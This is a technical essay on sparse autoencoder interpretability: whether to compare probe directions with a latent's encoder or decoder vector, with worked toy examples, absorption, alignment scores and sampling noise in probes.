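The two directions are about 39 degrees apart, and both are correct. The filter detects the concept better, with an AUROC of 0.85 when activations are projected onto it, compared with 0.74 for the difference of means, if the classes are bell-shaped. But the concept moves activations along (1, 0).

Now imagine an ideal latent for this concept, with the filter as its encoder vector and the pattern as its decoder vector. Its cosines with the two probes are as follows:

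| Probe direction | Encoder vector (1.25, −1) | Decoder vector (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier probe (1.25, −1) | 1 | 0.78 |
| Difference of means (1, 0) | 0.78 | 1 |

With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, a researcher who compares the probe with the wrong one of the latent's two vectors reports that the dictionary lacks the concept, even though the same latent's other vector matches the probe perfectly.

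The dot product of a mismatched pair is still a reasonable measure of an effect. For a classifier probe and a decoder vector, it is how much the probe's score rises when the latent adds one unit of that vector. Chanin and colleagues needed this quantity to show that the "short" latent supplies spelling information. For a difference of means and an encoder vector, it is the average gap between the latent's input on examples with the concept and its input on examples without it, before the bias and the cutoff. But a cosine of 1 is the wrong standard for these pairs, because even a perfect latent may score lower.

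### Experiments with concept vectors

The gap between filter and pattern can be much larger than 39 degrees. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) studied this gap for concept activation vectors, the probes Kim and colleagues introduced for image networks. It simulated two-dimensional activations in which the concept adds (1, 0) and everything else is random noise.

In one experiment they added a further source of noise along a single line and rotated that line. Write τ for its angle from the second axis, so that the line points along (sin τ, cos τ), and σ² for the variance of the ordinary noise. If the extra noise has a variance of 1, the filter that lets the least noise through points along

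(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

At 0 degrees the second entry is zero, because noise perpendicular to the concept doesn't harm the readout. It is zero again at 90 degrees, because a filter can't cancel noise parallel to the concept without cancelling the concept too. In between, the filter tilts away from the noise. At 45 degrees with σ² = 0.125, the formula gives (1, −0.8), the filter from the worked example. At 80 degrees with σ² = 0.01, it gives about (1, −4.26), whose cosine with the concept's direction is only 0.23. The difference of means stays at (1, 0) throughout, apart from sampling error.

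Another experiment stretched the first axis by a factor of 1,000, which multiplies the first entry of the difference of means by 1,000. Logistic regression instead divides the filter's first entry by 1,000, because a smaller weight on larger numbers gives the same predictions. A small error in the second entry can then dominate the filter's direction. For example, if limited data had left the filter at (1, 0.01), stretching would turn it into (0.001, 0.01), and its cosine with the concept would drop from almost 1 to 0.1. Pahde and colleagues note that rescaling the neurons first would help, but that people who train concept vectors commonly skip this step.

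They also tested real image networks, using pairs of pictures that differ only in one controlled concept: a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, extra brightness in an X-ray of a hand, or a particular body part on a synthetic bird. They treated the difference between each pair's activations as the true concept direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and for all three concepts, the difference of means had a higher cosine with this direction than the weights of a support vector machine did. The support vector machine was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

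The first of these results follows largely from how the experiment defines the "true" direction. It uses the shift in activations when someone adds the concept, which is also the definition of a pattern. A test that defined the true direction as the best detector would have favored the classifier. So the experiment doesn't show that patterns are the right directions in general, but it does show that the distinction between patterns and classifiers matters in real networks, where the noise could have been even enough to make the two directions coincide.

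In a last toy experiment, Pahde and colleagues set up a classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept that moves activations along (1, 1). The dot product is zero, so adding the concept doesn't change the classifier's output. A standard sensitivity test correctly gave zero when they used the difference of means, but when they used a filter, the result depended on the angle of the noise. They recommend patterns for testing or changing what a network relies on, but accept that filters may be better for deciding whether a concept is present.

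### Is an encoder vector really a filter?

Training adjusts an SAE's encoder, without using labels, so that a few decoder vectors add up to a close approximation of the activation. The encoder learns to detect concepts at most as a by-product.

One difference between a latent's encoder and a classifier is the cutoff. Logistic regression places its boundary between examples with and without the concept, whereas a latent's bias has to keep the latent inactive most of the time. The encoder in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of steering with SAEs, also has a learned threshold for each latent. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the cutoff, so a latent whose encoder vector is exactly parallel to the probe can still miss many examples of the concept.

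The more interesting difference is that latents share the work of reconstruction. What a latent should detect depends on what the other latents already supply, and this can turn its encoder vector away from the concept. In the appendix to their absorption paper, Chanin and colleagues write down a family of weights that shows how. There are two concepts with perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, both of length 1. The parent, f₁, might be "starts with S", and the child, f₂, might be "short". The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation is either f₁, f₁ + f₂ or zero. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

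| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

When only the parent concept is present, the parent latent has an activation of 1, the child latent has an activation of 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. When both concepts are present, the parent latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the child latent has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is then

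(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

It is perfect for every value of δ. But the two activations add up to 2 − δ, so a penalty on total activation gets smaller as δ grows. Training therefore favors δ = 1, where the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present. (The proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer. Holding it to length 1 would require a larger activation, and the total would fall from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1, which is still a saving.)

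Chanin and colleagues found the same arrangement when they trained a small SAE on four concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the encoder and decoder vectors both matched the true directions. When one concept (the child) depended on another (the parent), the parent latent's encoder vector gained a negative component along the child's direction, and the child latent's decoder vector gained a positive component along the parent's.

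Someone searching this dictionary for the parent concept, with f₁ as the probe direction and δ = 1, would get these cosines:

| Latent | Encoder vector | Cosine with f₁ | Decoder vector | Cosine with f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − f₂ | 0.71 | f₁ | 1 |
| Child | f₂ | 0 | f₁ + f₂ | 0.71 |

The parent latent has a perfect decoder cosine, although it misses every example that contains the child. In the trained toy model, the parent occurs 25% of the time and the child 5%, so the latent misses one in five parent examples. The encoder cosine of 0.71 reflects this problem, but a latent that is slightly misaligned in general could have the same cosine.

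For the child latent, the encoder is misleading. Its cosine of 0 suggests that the latent is unrelated to the parent concept, even though the latent supplies the entire parent direction whenever both concepts occur. The decoder cosine of 0.71 reflects this contribution, but it could lead someone to treat a detector for one word as a detector for a whole letter.

The analogy still holds in a weaker form. An encoder vector is better understood as a filter for whatever its latent detects, which may differ from the concept its decoder vector represents. For example, f₁ − f₂ works as a filter for "starts with S and isn't 'short'", a concept people are unlikely to train a probe for.

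Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors might help to reveal absorption, but warn that it could have other causes. In the two-dimensional example, for instance, the ideal latent's two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.78 even though no absorption is involved.

Absorption is probably messier in practice than in the table. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the parent latent activated weakly (0.22) on an input with both concepts at full strength, and switched off once the parent's strength fell to 0.75. For intermediate values of δ, the parent latent's encoder cosine is 1/√(1 + δ²) and the child latent's decoder cosine is δ/√(1 + δ²). At δ = 0.5 these are 0.89 and 0.45. The real "short" latent's decoder cosine was 0.12, lower than the 0.45 at δ = 0.5.

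The table also assumes that the probe finds f₁. In the trained toy model, the child is present in a fifth of the parent's examples and in none of the others, so the difference of means is f₁ + 0.2f₂. It includes everything that tends to accompany the concept, even what isn't part of it. The f₂ component lowers the parent latent's decoder cosine only from 1 to 0.98, but raises the child latent's from 0.71 to 0.83, enough to pass a threshold of 0.8. A linear classifier does better here because it can separate the classes perfectly using f₁ alone. In Pahde and colleagues' simulations, where the noise was unrelated to the concept, the difference of means did better.

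### The case for each vector

People who compare latents usually prefer the decoder. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, matched latents across dictionaries by decoder cosine, citing an argument from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Training shapes encoder weights both to detect the right concept and to reduce interference from others, while decoder weights determine a latent's effect on the rest of the network. *Steering LLMs?* describes the encoder as discriminative and the decoder as generative, and takes decoder vectors as the learned representations of concepts. Although it also treats an SAE as a collection of unlabeled probes, which would seem to favor the encoder, the choice makes sense because its purpose is steering, or pushing activations in a chosen direction.

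*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* adds a geometric argument. Activations in language models cluster around a common mean direction. An encoder vector close to that direction would make its latent active on almost every input, so training for sparsity pushes encoder vectors away from it. Two encoder vectors might then be similar because both were pushed away from the mean direction, even if their latents represent different things.

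The reasoning is plausible, but the reported angles are weak evidence for it. The median angle from the mean direction was 88 to 93 degrees for encoder vectors and 90 to 94 degrees for decoder vectors. Those ranges are nearly the same, and a random vector in a space with hundreds of dimensions would also be close to 90 degrees from the mean.

An experiment in the same paper is more persuasive. Two latents in an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M had a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of only 0.21. The researchers chose prompts on which both latents were inactive, such as "The committee's primary", and added a small amount of one decoder vector or the other to the model's activations. On average, this raised the model's score for the next word "aim" by 0.47 more than adding the decoder vectors of two control latents. So latents that respond to different contexts can push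 the model toward the same word, and for this pair the high decoder cosine reflected that shared effect.

That paper's data show the decoder's weakness just as clearly. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, about 30% were active on nearly the same tokens, but 21.5% were active on almost entirely different ones. In one such pair, with a decoder cosine of 0.76, one latent responded to "they" and the other to "he" and "she".

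None of these arguments for the decoder was made with probes in mind. They apply when comparing two decoder vectors, because both are patterns. A classifier probe is a filter, so the arguments don't apply when comparing a decoder vector with a probe.

The argument for the encoder is based on detection, which was Chanin and colleagues' aim when they selected their first-letter latents. Doumanoglou and colleagues also use filters for detection, but in image networks. Their filters show where in a picture a concept such as sky or fur is present, but not whether the network's prediction depends on it. To find that out, they move the activation along the pattern and measure how the prediction changes.

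Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, think it is unclear which vector is a latent's "true" direction, and note that people use the encoder for detection and the decoder for steering. Their training method requires the dot product of the two vectors to be exactly 1, but the vectors can still point in different directions, so this doesn't settle the question. In the two-dimensional example, an encoder vector of (1, −0.8) and a decoder vector of (1, 0) have a dot product of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.78.

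Some SAEs, such as Walker's, use the same vector for the encoder and decoder, so there is no choice to make. But one vector can't be both the best filter and the exact pattern when the two differ. In the example, a vector halfway between them would have a cosine similarity of 0.94 with either probe, which is a decent compromise.

Which vector to use therefore depends on the claim. To argue that a dictionary has a latent that detects a concept, it makes sense to compare a classifier probe with the encoder vectors and then check when the latent with the highest cosine is active. To argue that a latent adds the concept's direction to the reconstruction, it makes sense to compare a difference of means with the decoder vectors. A researcher who has only a classifier probe can multiply it by the covariance matrix Σ before comparing it with the decoder vectors, or use a covariance-weighted cosine,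 which rescales the whole space. Calculating both the encoder and decoder cosines takes very little extra computation, and a large gap between them is a good reason to look at the latent more closely.

By this standard, Chanin and colleagues made the right comparison when they selected latents, but their plots compare decoder vectors with classifier probes. The cosine of about 0.6 for the main "starts with S" latent comes from one of those plots. It may be below 1 partly because of this pairing rather than any fault in the latent. The size of this effect depends on the covariance of Gemma's activations in that layer.

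## How far apart are encoder and decoder vectors in trained dictionaries?

If a probe direction is parallel to a latent's encoder vector, its cosine with the decoder vector equals the cosine between the encoder and decoder vectors. When those two vectors are nearly parallel, it hardly matters which one a researcher compares with the probe, but they are not nearly parallel in most dictionaries that researchers have measured.

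### Measured cosines

An early figure comes from *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), in which Neel Nanda reproduced an SAE study by the AI company Anthropic. Nanda trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. Among latents active on at least one token in 10,000, the median cosine between encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. The cosines had two slight peaks, near 0.5 and 0.75, which Nanda couldn't explain. Nanda took the gap between encoder and decoder vectors as evidence that they do different jobs, similar to those of a filter and a pattern.

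Some later dictionaries have a smaller gap. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found that the mean encoder-decoder cosine in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-9B was about 0.8 (37 degrees) in most layers but fell to about 0.55 (57 degrees) in early ones. In Llama Scope, a similar public collection for Llama-3.1-8B, the means were well below Gemma Scope's at every depth. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, which covers hundreds of SAEs, reports median angles between 24 and 50 degrees (cosines of 0.91 to 0.64), depending on the SAE family.

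These figures put the main "starts with S" latent, with its decoder cosine of about 0.6, in a better light. Its dictionary is for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. If the early layers of the 2B model resemble those of the 9B model, a latent whose encoder vector matched the probe perfectly would typically have a decoder cosine of about 0.55. A cosine of 0.6 might then be about as high as anyone should expect. (This is only suggestive, since 0.55 is an average over latents in a different model.)

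The probe is rarely parallel to either vector. Write s for its cosine with the encoder vector and ρ for the cosine between the encoder and decoder vectors. Its cosine with the decoder vector must then lie between

sρ − √(1 − s²)·√(1 − ρ²) and sρ + √(1 − s²)·√(1 − ρ²)

If the probe's cosine similarity with the encoder vector is s = 0.9, and the encoder and decoder vectors have cosine similarity ρ = 0.8, then the probe's cosine similarity with the decoder vector can be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. The midpoint, 0.72, is the expected value if the probe and the decoder vector deviate from the encoder vector in unrelated directions. So even in a dictionary whose encoder and decoder vectors are fairly close, a very good encoder match reveals little about the decoder match.

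Liu and Deng's results show how much the choice between encoder and decoder vectors can matter. They compared latents with the vectors that a model uses for individual words, rather than with probes. In Llama's early layers, hardly any decoder vectors pointed toward a coherent group of output words, while many encoder vectors pointed toward a coherent group of input words. In the late layers, the pattern was reversed. Someone who looked only at decoder vectors would conclude that the early latents were unrelated to particular words. Part of this contrast arises because Llama has separate sets of vectors for input and output words. Gemma uses one set for both, and the two comparisons gave similar results there.

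### The alignment score

Brzozowski and Chung measure the relation between a latent's two vectors by a dot product, which they call the alignment score:

aᵢ = eᵢ·dᵢ

Adding one unit of dᵢ to an activation raises the latent's own input by aᵢ, so at a score of 1 the input rises by exactly the amount added.

The ideal dot product between an encoder vector e and its decoder vector d is 1 in a dictionary with one latent, no biases and a single nonzero activation x to reconstruct. Perfect reconstruction requires x = (e·x)d, so x must be a multiple αd of the decoder vector. Substituting αd for x gives αd = α(e·d)d, which holds only if e·d = 1.

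Brzozowski and Chung prefer the dot product to the cosine because it stays the same if the encoder vector doubles in length and the decoder vector halves, a change that has no effect on the reconstruction. That isn't much of a reason, since the cosine stays the same too. The real difference is that the dot product depends on the vectors' lengths:

aᵢ = ‖eᵢ‖ ‖dᵢ‖ cos(eᵢ, dᵢ)

A score of 1 is therefore compatible with any positive cosine. Nanda's dictionary seems to be an example. A commenter plotted the dot products for one of the published dictionaries and found that they clustered near 1 for frequently active latents, though the median cosine was 0.5.

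In public SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the scores had two peaks, with many latents near 1 and a substantial share near 0. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the scores near 0 to encoder and decoder vectors that are almost perpendicular. If a latent's vectors are exactly perpendicular, no probe can have a cosine above 0.71 with both.

Brzozowski and Chung suspect that the low-scoring latents are artifacts of training. In an SAE for a small Pythia model, the score had a correlation of 0.65 with a latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in a second, larger dictionary, which tests whether another training run finds the same latent. The score's correlation with interpretability, measured by how well a language model's description of the latent predicts its activations, was only 0.32. The score therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in the first measure and 10%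 in the second. A score near 0 is a decent reason to distrust a latent, but a score near 1 is only weak evidence that the latent is interpretable.

The gap between encoder and decoder vectors also seems useful. When Brzozowski and Chung forced each latent to use the same vector for encoding and decoding, fewer latents were permanently inactive, but reconstruction got worse. Fixing only the dot product of the two vectors at 1 reduced the number of inactive latents and improved reconstruction.

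### What determines the encoder's direction?

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* attributes the gap between encoder and decoder vectors to the encoder's role as a gate. To keep its latent inactive most of the time, the encoder vector has to be angled away from the mean activation direction. Activations cluster closely around that direction. In the models tested, a region containing 95% of them typically covered 5–15% of the surface of a sphere, compared with 95% if they were spread evenly.

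As the previous section explained, the angles to the mean direction are weak evidence that encoder vectors turn away from it. Angles to individual activations are somewhat better evidence. Encoder vectors were usually 1 to 6 degrees closer to perpendicular than decoder vectors, as predicted, but the effect is small. A bias is also a simpler way to keep a latent inactive, because if the mean direction adds the same amount to the latent's input every time, the bias can cancel it without any change to the encoder vector. The vector needs to turn only if that amount varies between activations, and it then turns to reduce interference, as any filter does with a distractor.

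The paper's preference for decoder vectors suits its purpose of finding redundant latents. Two latents with nearly identical decoder vectors write nearly the same thing into the network, whatever activates them, so the paper counts a pair as redundant if their decoder cosine is at least 0.7. It also argues that latents with different decoder vectors can't have identical encoder vectors in an optimal SAE. This is probably because two such latents would be active together, so a single latent could write the sum of their outputs with a lower sparsity penalty.

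Real SAEs are not always optimal. About 60% of the latents in Nanda's dictionary were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of them had almost the same encoder vector (97.5% had a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average), but their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. A second training run produced a similar group with almost the same shared encoder direction. Nanda could not find a meaning for this direction. The same commenter suggested that these latents were slowly becoming permanently inactive, and that their encoder vectors had converged on whichever direction best kept them inactive. If so, this is an extreme version of the gating argument.

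The shared direction can also mislead anyone who matches probes to encoder vectors. A probe that happened to lie near it would match more than 9,000 latents at once, none with a known meaning.

Otherwise, the gating argument gives little reason to avoid encoder vectors when matching probes. A difference of means subtracts whatever the two sets of activations share, including most of the mean direction, and a classifier probe can account for the mean with its offset. Probe directions therefore don't particularly tend to point along the mean, so an encoder vector can point away from the mean without being less aligned with the probe.

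### Do the two vectors pick out the same latent?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors.

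A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents passed, compared with 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. The two matchings therefore agreed on at least 42% of latents, and probably on many more, because the average cosine where they agreed was 0.72, which implies that many agreeing pairs fell below the cutoff. Where they disagreed, the average was 0.33. That is higher than the 0.15 or so that the best of 32,768 random vectors would reach in a space of that size, but still too low for a close match.

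O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, found a similar pattern between dictionaries with different training data. They matched Gemma Scope latents to those of an SAE they had trained on medical questions and answers. Most latents with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, but a smaller group matched different latents by encoder than by decoder.

The natural interpretation is that when a dictionary contains a close counterpart to a latent, the latent's encoder and decoder vectors both match it, and when it doesn't, they match different latents, neither of them close. The same probably holds for probes. Paulo and Belrose's matching gives each latent its own partner, whereas a probe search takes the latent with the highest cosine, but the two methods agreed for most of their latents. If the encoder and decoder vectors give different best matches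 for a probe, the dictionary may therefore have no good match for it.

The cosines from both studies don't carry over to comparisons with a probe direction, because the studies compared encoder vectors with encoder vectors and decoder vectors with decoder vectors. Two copies of the same latent would score 1 on both comparisons even if its encoder and decoder vectors were 60 degrees apart. A single probe direction couldn't score 1 against both of those vectors.

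### An audit of decoder matches

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether latents that match a concept by decoder cosine also do anything when the concept is present. The first part of the test used a toy network that compresses 32 inputs into 8 dimensions and then rebuilds them. The network gives each input its own direction, so the targets are known exactly without a probe. It represented 22 of the inputs well and dropped the other 10.

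Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations. In a TopK SAE, only the k latents with the largest inputs can be active at once. For each of the 22 directions, Bal found the decoder vector with the highest absolute cosine similarity and called the direction recovered if that value was at least 0.90. The SAE recovered all 22 directions with k = 4, but only about 11% of them with k = 13.

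Bal then presented each input on its own, set its matched latent to zero, and compared the drop in that input's output with the average change in the other outputs. The ratio of the two is the ablation specificity. Its median was 169 for the k = 4 dictionary and exactly 0 for the k = 13 dictionary. In the k = 13 dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active in 500 samples, so setting them to zero changed nothing.

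Across both dictionaries, cosine similarity correlated with the logarithm of ablation specificity at 0.657. A higher cosine usually meant a more specific effect, but there were many exceptions.

According to Bal's abstract, the 17 inactive latents passed the 0.90 threshold, but most can't have done so if the dictionary recovered only 11% of the directions. That recovery rate is also about what chance would give, since 128 random vectors in eight dimensions would come within a cosine of 0.90 of about 11% of directions. Most of these matches were probably just the nearest vectors available, which makes their inactivity less surprising.

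A later run is more troubling for the cosine. Bal retrained both dictionaries with settings that make the results repeatable:

| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but matched latent never active | 2 | 3 |
| Cosines of those matches | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |
| Correlation of cosine with log specificity, active latents only | 0.859 | 0.471 |

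(The k = 13 dictionary went from recovering about 2 directions to recovering 18, so nobody should put much weight on the exact counts. Bal audited only one training run of each.)

Here, five latents lay almost exactly along the target direction but were never active for it. Bal traced all five to the same cause. The toy network had stored some inputs in pairs that point in opposite directions. Inputs 1 and 8, for instance, have a cosine of −0.9998. The SAE used one latent for the line through both, with its decoder vector pointing toward input 1. That latent was active whenever input 1 appeared but never for input 8, because a latent's activation can't be negative. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so the latent counted as a match for both inputs.

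Keeping the sign of the cosine removes all five cases. The cosine with input 8 would be −0.9997, which isn't a match under any positive threshold. Switching to encoder vectors but still ignoring the sign probably would not have helped, since an encoder vector that responds to input 1 should also point away from input 8. A probe trained on labeled examples has a definite sign, so discarding the sign is unnecessary.

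Bal presents the audit as evidence that a decoder vector can point in the right direction even though the encoder never selects the latent. The evidence is weaker when the cosine's sign is kept. It then consists of a match at 0.92 in the first run, whose sign Bal doesn't give, and one at 0.924 that appeared when the second run was repeated on a Windows computer. Bal's explanation for such cases is that other latents always have larger inputs and fill the k available places. This can happen at any encoder cosine.

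The antipodal pairs do show that a latent can work well for steering toward an input even if it is useless for detecting that input. When Bal forced the shared latent to a negative value, which the SAE itself would never do, the output for input 8, which the latent does not detect, rose, with an effect 310 times the average effect on other outputs.

Bal also audited a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as beekeeping and cartography. For each concept, Bal compared the decoder vectors with the difference of means between eight prompts about the concept and eight others. At a lower cosine threshold of 0.5, 7 of the 83 concepts (about 8%) had a match. The studies of letters, refusal and board games did not measure concept coverage with a cosine threshold. One of the seven matched latents never activated on its concept's prompts, though eight prompts are much weaker evidence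 than 500 samples. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34. At a value of 1, removing the latent affects the concept's own words no more than those of other concepts.

One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with positive cosines for some and negative cosines for others. Bal suggests that the dictionary has too few separate directions, but accepts that the targets could be the cause, which seems at least as likely. With eight prompts on each side, the two lists can easily differ by accident, and when Bal reused one set of sentences with different country names, more concepts shared the same latent.

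### What each kind of match supports

A decoder match is evidence of what a latent writes, and an encoder match is evidence of what raises its pre-activation. Neither shows that the latent is active on the concept, which in a TopK SAE also depends on the pre-activations of all the other latents. An encoder match with an alignment score near 0 is particularly suspect, since the latent may be one of many that share an encoder direction for no meaningful reason.

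If the same latent comes first on both vectors, with a positive cosine each time, the dictionary probably does contain a counterpart to the probe. Demanding a high cosine on both is a different matter. The highest value that a single probe can reach with both vectors at once is

√((1 + ρ)/2)

where ρ is again the cosine between the latent's own vectors. That is 0.95 for a typical Gemma Scope latent and 0.87 for the median latent in Nanda's dictionary, which could therefore never pass a double threshold of 0.9. Using a separate probe for each vector, a classifier probe for the encoder and a difference of means for the decoder, avoids this limit.

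## Why do equally accurate probes point in different directions?

Choosing a classifier probe for the encoder vectors and a difference of means for the decoder vectors doesn't determine a unique direction for either comparison. Many directions can have the same AUROC, because AUROC is a single number while a direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions can vary in 2,303 independent ways. The direction a researcher gets depends on how they fit the probe, which examples they have, what they contrast the concept with, and how the network represents the concept.

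### Separable data

In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can split d + 1 examples into any two groups, unless the examples line up in some special way. Activations often have thousands of dimensions and probe datasets often have a few hundred examples, so a probe can almost always split its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic regression probes for 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars, on activations from the image classifier ResNet50. Each probe had 50 training images with the object and 50 without it, and all 148 probes split their training images perfectly.

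Logistic regression has no optimal weight vector when the data can be split perfectly. An example's margin m is its score, with the sign flipped for examples without the concept, and the example adds log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) to the loss. Once a weight vector w splits the data perfectly, doubling w doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so w can grow without limit and only its direction can converge. That direction depends on the optimizer. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note, stochastic gradient descent tends toward the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes and is also what a support vector machine is trained to find. Adam, another common optimizer, gives markedly different weights.

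Most researchers add an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the average loss. This gives one answer for each λ, but the direction changes with λ. Under a very strong penalty, w stays close to zero and every example has nearly the same influence. For two classes of equal size, the gradient of the average loss at w = 0 is −(μ⁺ − μ⁻)/4. Balancing it against the penalty's gradient, λw, gives

w ≈ (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / (4λ)

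which is a scaled-down difference of means. Under a very weak penalty, w is long, and an example with margin m adds only about e⁻ᵐ to the loss. The examples with the smallest margins then dominate, so the best direction is the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, the maximum-margin direction.

For example, suppose the activations with the concept are (1, 0) and (1, 4), and those without it are (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The difference of means points along (1, 2), and the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). Both split the four examples perfectly, but their cosine is only 1/√5, or about 0.45. As the regularization penalty weakens, logistic regression moves from the first direction to the second. We can't tell from the training data which is better. If a new example of the concept were at (0.5, −1), only (1, 0) would classify it correctly, while if it were at (−0.5, 2), only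 (1, 2) would.

When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, some vectors are perpendicular to every training activation, and adding one to w changes no training score. An L2 penalty removes this component because it makes w longer without changing the fit to the data. Without a penalty, gradient descent from random weights leaves the component at its starting value, since every gradient step is a combination of training activations. A different seed then gives a different probe with identical training scores.

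In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) probed a network that recognizes individual gorillas to see whether it also represents their sex. Their training images were perfectly separable by sex. In the second half of the network, changing the strength of the probe's L2 penalty moved the AUROC on unseen gorillas by only 0.008 on average, but it changed which training images the probe depended on most. A similar AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe's direction has stayed the same.

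Logistic regression and a support vector machine gave nearly parallel directions in those layers, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. On separable data, both methods approach the maximum-margin direction when the penalty is weak, so their agreement is poor evidence that either direction is the only correct one for the concept. The difference of means reached an AUROC of only 0.77. That fits the distinction between filters and patterns, but the training images showed just 46 adult gorillas, so some of the gap could also be due to the particular animals.

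### Redundant encoding

A network may also represent the same concept more than once. Suppose a concept adds equal amounts of two perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂, and the shift along each is four times the standard deviation of the noise. A probe along either direction works, and so does a probe along their sum. A latent that points exactly along u₁ gets very different cosines with the three:

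| Probe direction | AUROC | Cosine with a latent along u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.998 | 1 |
| u₂ | 0.998 | 0 |
| u₁ + u₂ | above 0.999 | 0.71 |

The sum has a slight advantage because it averages out some of the noise, but the advantage would be too small to detect on an ordinary test set. The difference of means and logistic regression with an L2 penalty would both return the sum. A probe trained with a penalty that favors few nonzero weights could return u₁ or u₂ alone if each lies along a single neuron, and which one it returned would depend on chance differences in the sample.

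Iterative nullspace projection is a procedure for finding more working directions after the first. *Null It Out* (2020) presents it as a way to remove gender from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. The procedure is to train a linear classifier, project every embedding onto the space perpendicular to the classifier's direction, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat. *Gender Bias in Meta-Embeddings* (2022) explains that one round isn't enough because other directions can still separate the classes. In *Null It Out*'s experiments, a linear support vector machine began with 100% accuracy at telling masculine words from feminine ones. Removing ten directions learned with this procedure hid gender from a linear classifier better than removing ten that people had chosen by subtracting pairs of gendered words.

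The procedure can return a second working direction even when there is no redundancy, so finding several doesn't show that the embeddings store gender in many separate places. In the two-dimensional example from the discussion of filters and patterns, the concept moves activations only along (1, 0), and the best filter points along (1.25, −1). Removing the filter direction leaves only (1, 1.25). The concept still shifts activations along that direction, so a new classifier gets an AUROC of 0.62.

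Removing the difference of means is more thorough because it gives the two classes the same mean. The gradient at w = 0 is then zero, so logistic regression can do no better than ignore the activations. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection. Most effects of the extra rounds appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, and the paper attributes them to the loss of dimensions rather than the removal of subtler traces of gender. The number of rounds is therefore a poor estimate of how many copies of a concept the network holds. In the redundant example, a single projection along u₁ + u₂ hides both copies.

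### Sampling noise

Even with a fixed method and a concept that has exactly one direction, each new sample of examples gives a slightly different probe. For a difference of means the size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the activations have d dimensions with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each, the true means are Δ apart, and there are n examples, half with the concept. The mean of n/2 examples has an error variance of 2/n in each dimension, so the difference between two such means has an error variance of 4/n. Over d dimensions, the squared length of the error is about 4d/n. In a large space, this random error is nearly perpendicular to the true difference. By Pythagoras,

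cos ≈ Δ / √(Δ² + 4d/n)

Two probes from independent samples each have this cosine with the true direction, and their cosine with each other is about its square. For Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions and a separation of Δ = 4:

| Examples | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two such probes | AUROC of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
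| 20,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.997 |

Two probes, each trained on 200 examples, could both have an AUROC of 0.92 and still be 75 degrees apart. The errors in each probe's direction are spread over thousands of dimensions and mostly cancel out when the probe scores a new activation, so they lower the AUROC much less than the cosine between the probes.

In real activations, some dimensions are far noisier than others. The formula still holds if we replace d with T, the sum of the variances over all dimensions, and take Δ to be the plain distance between the means.

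Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied one source of this noise, the random examples used as negatives. They kept the positives fixed and proved that a probe's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random negatives. The result covers logistic regression, support vector machines and the difference of means, and their experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal data were consistent with it.

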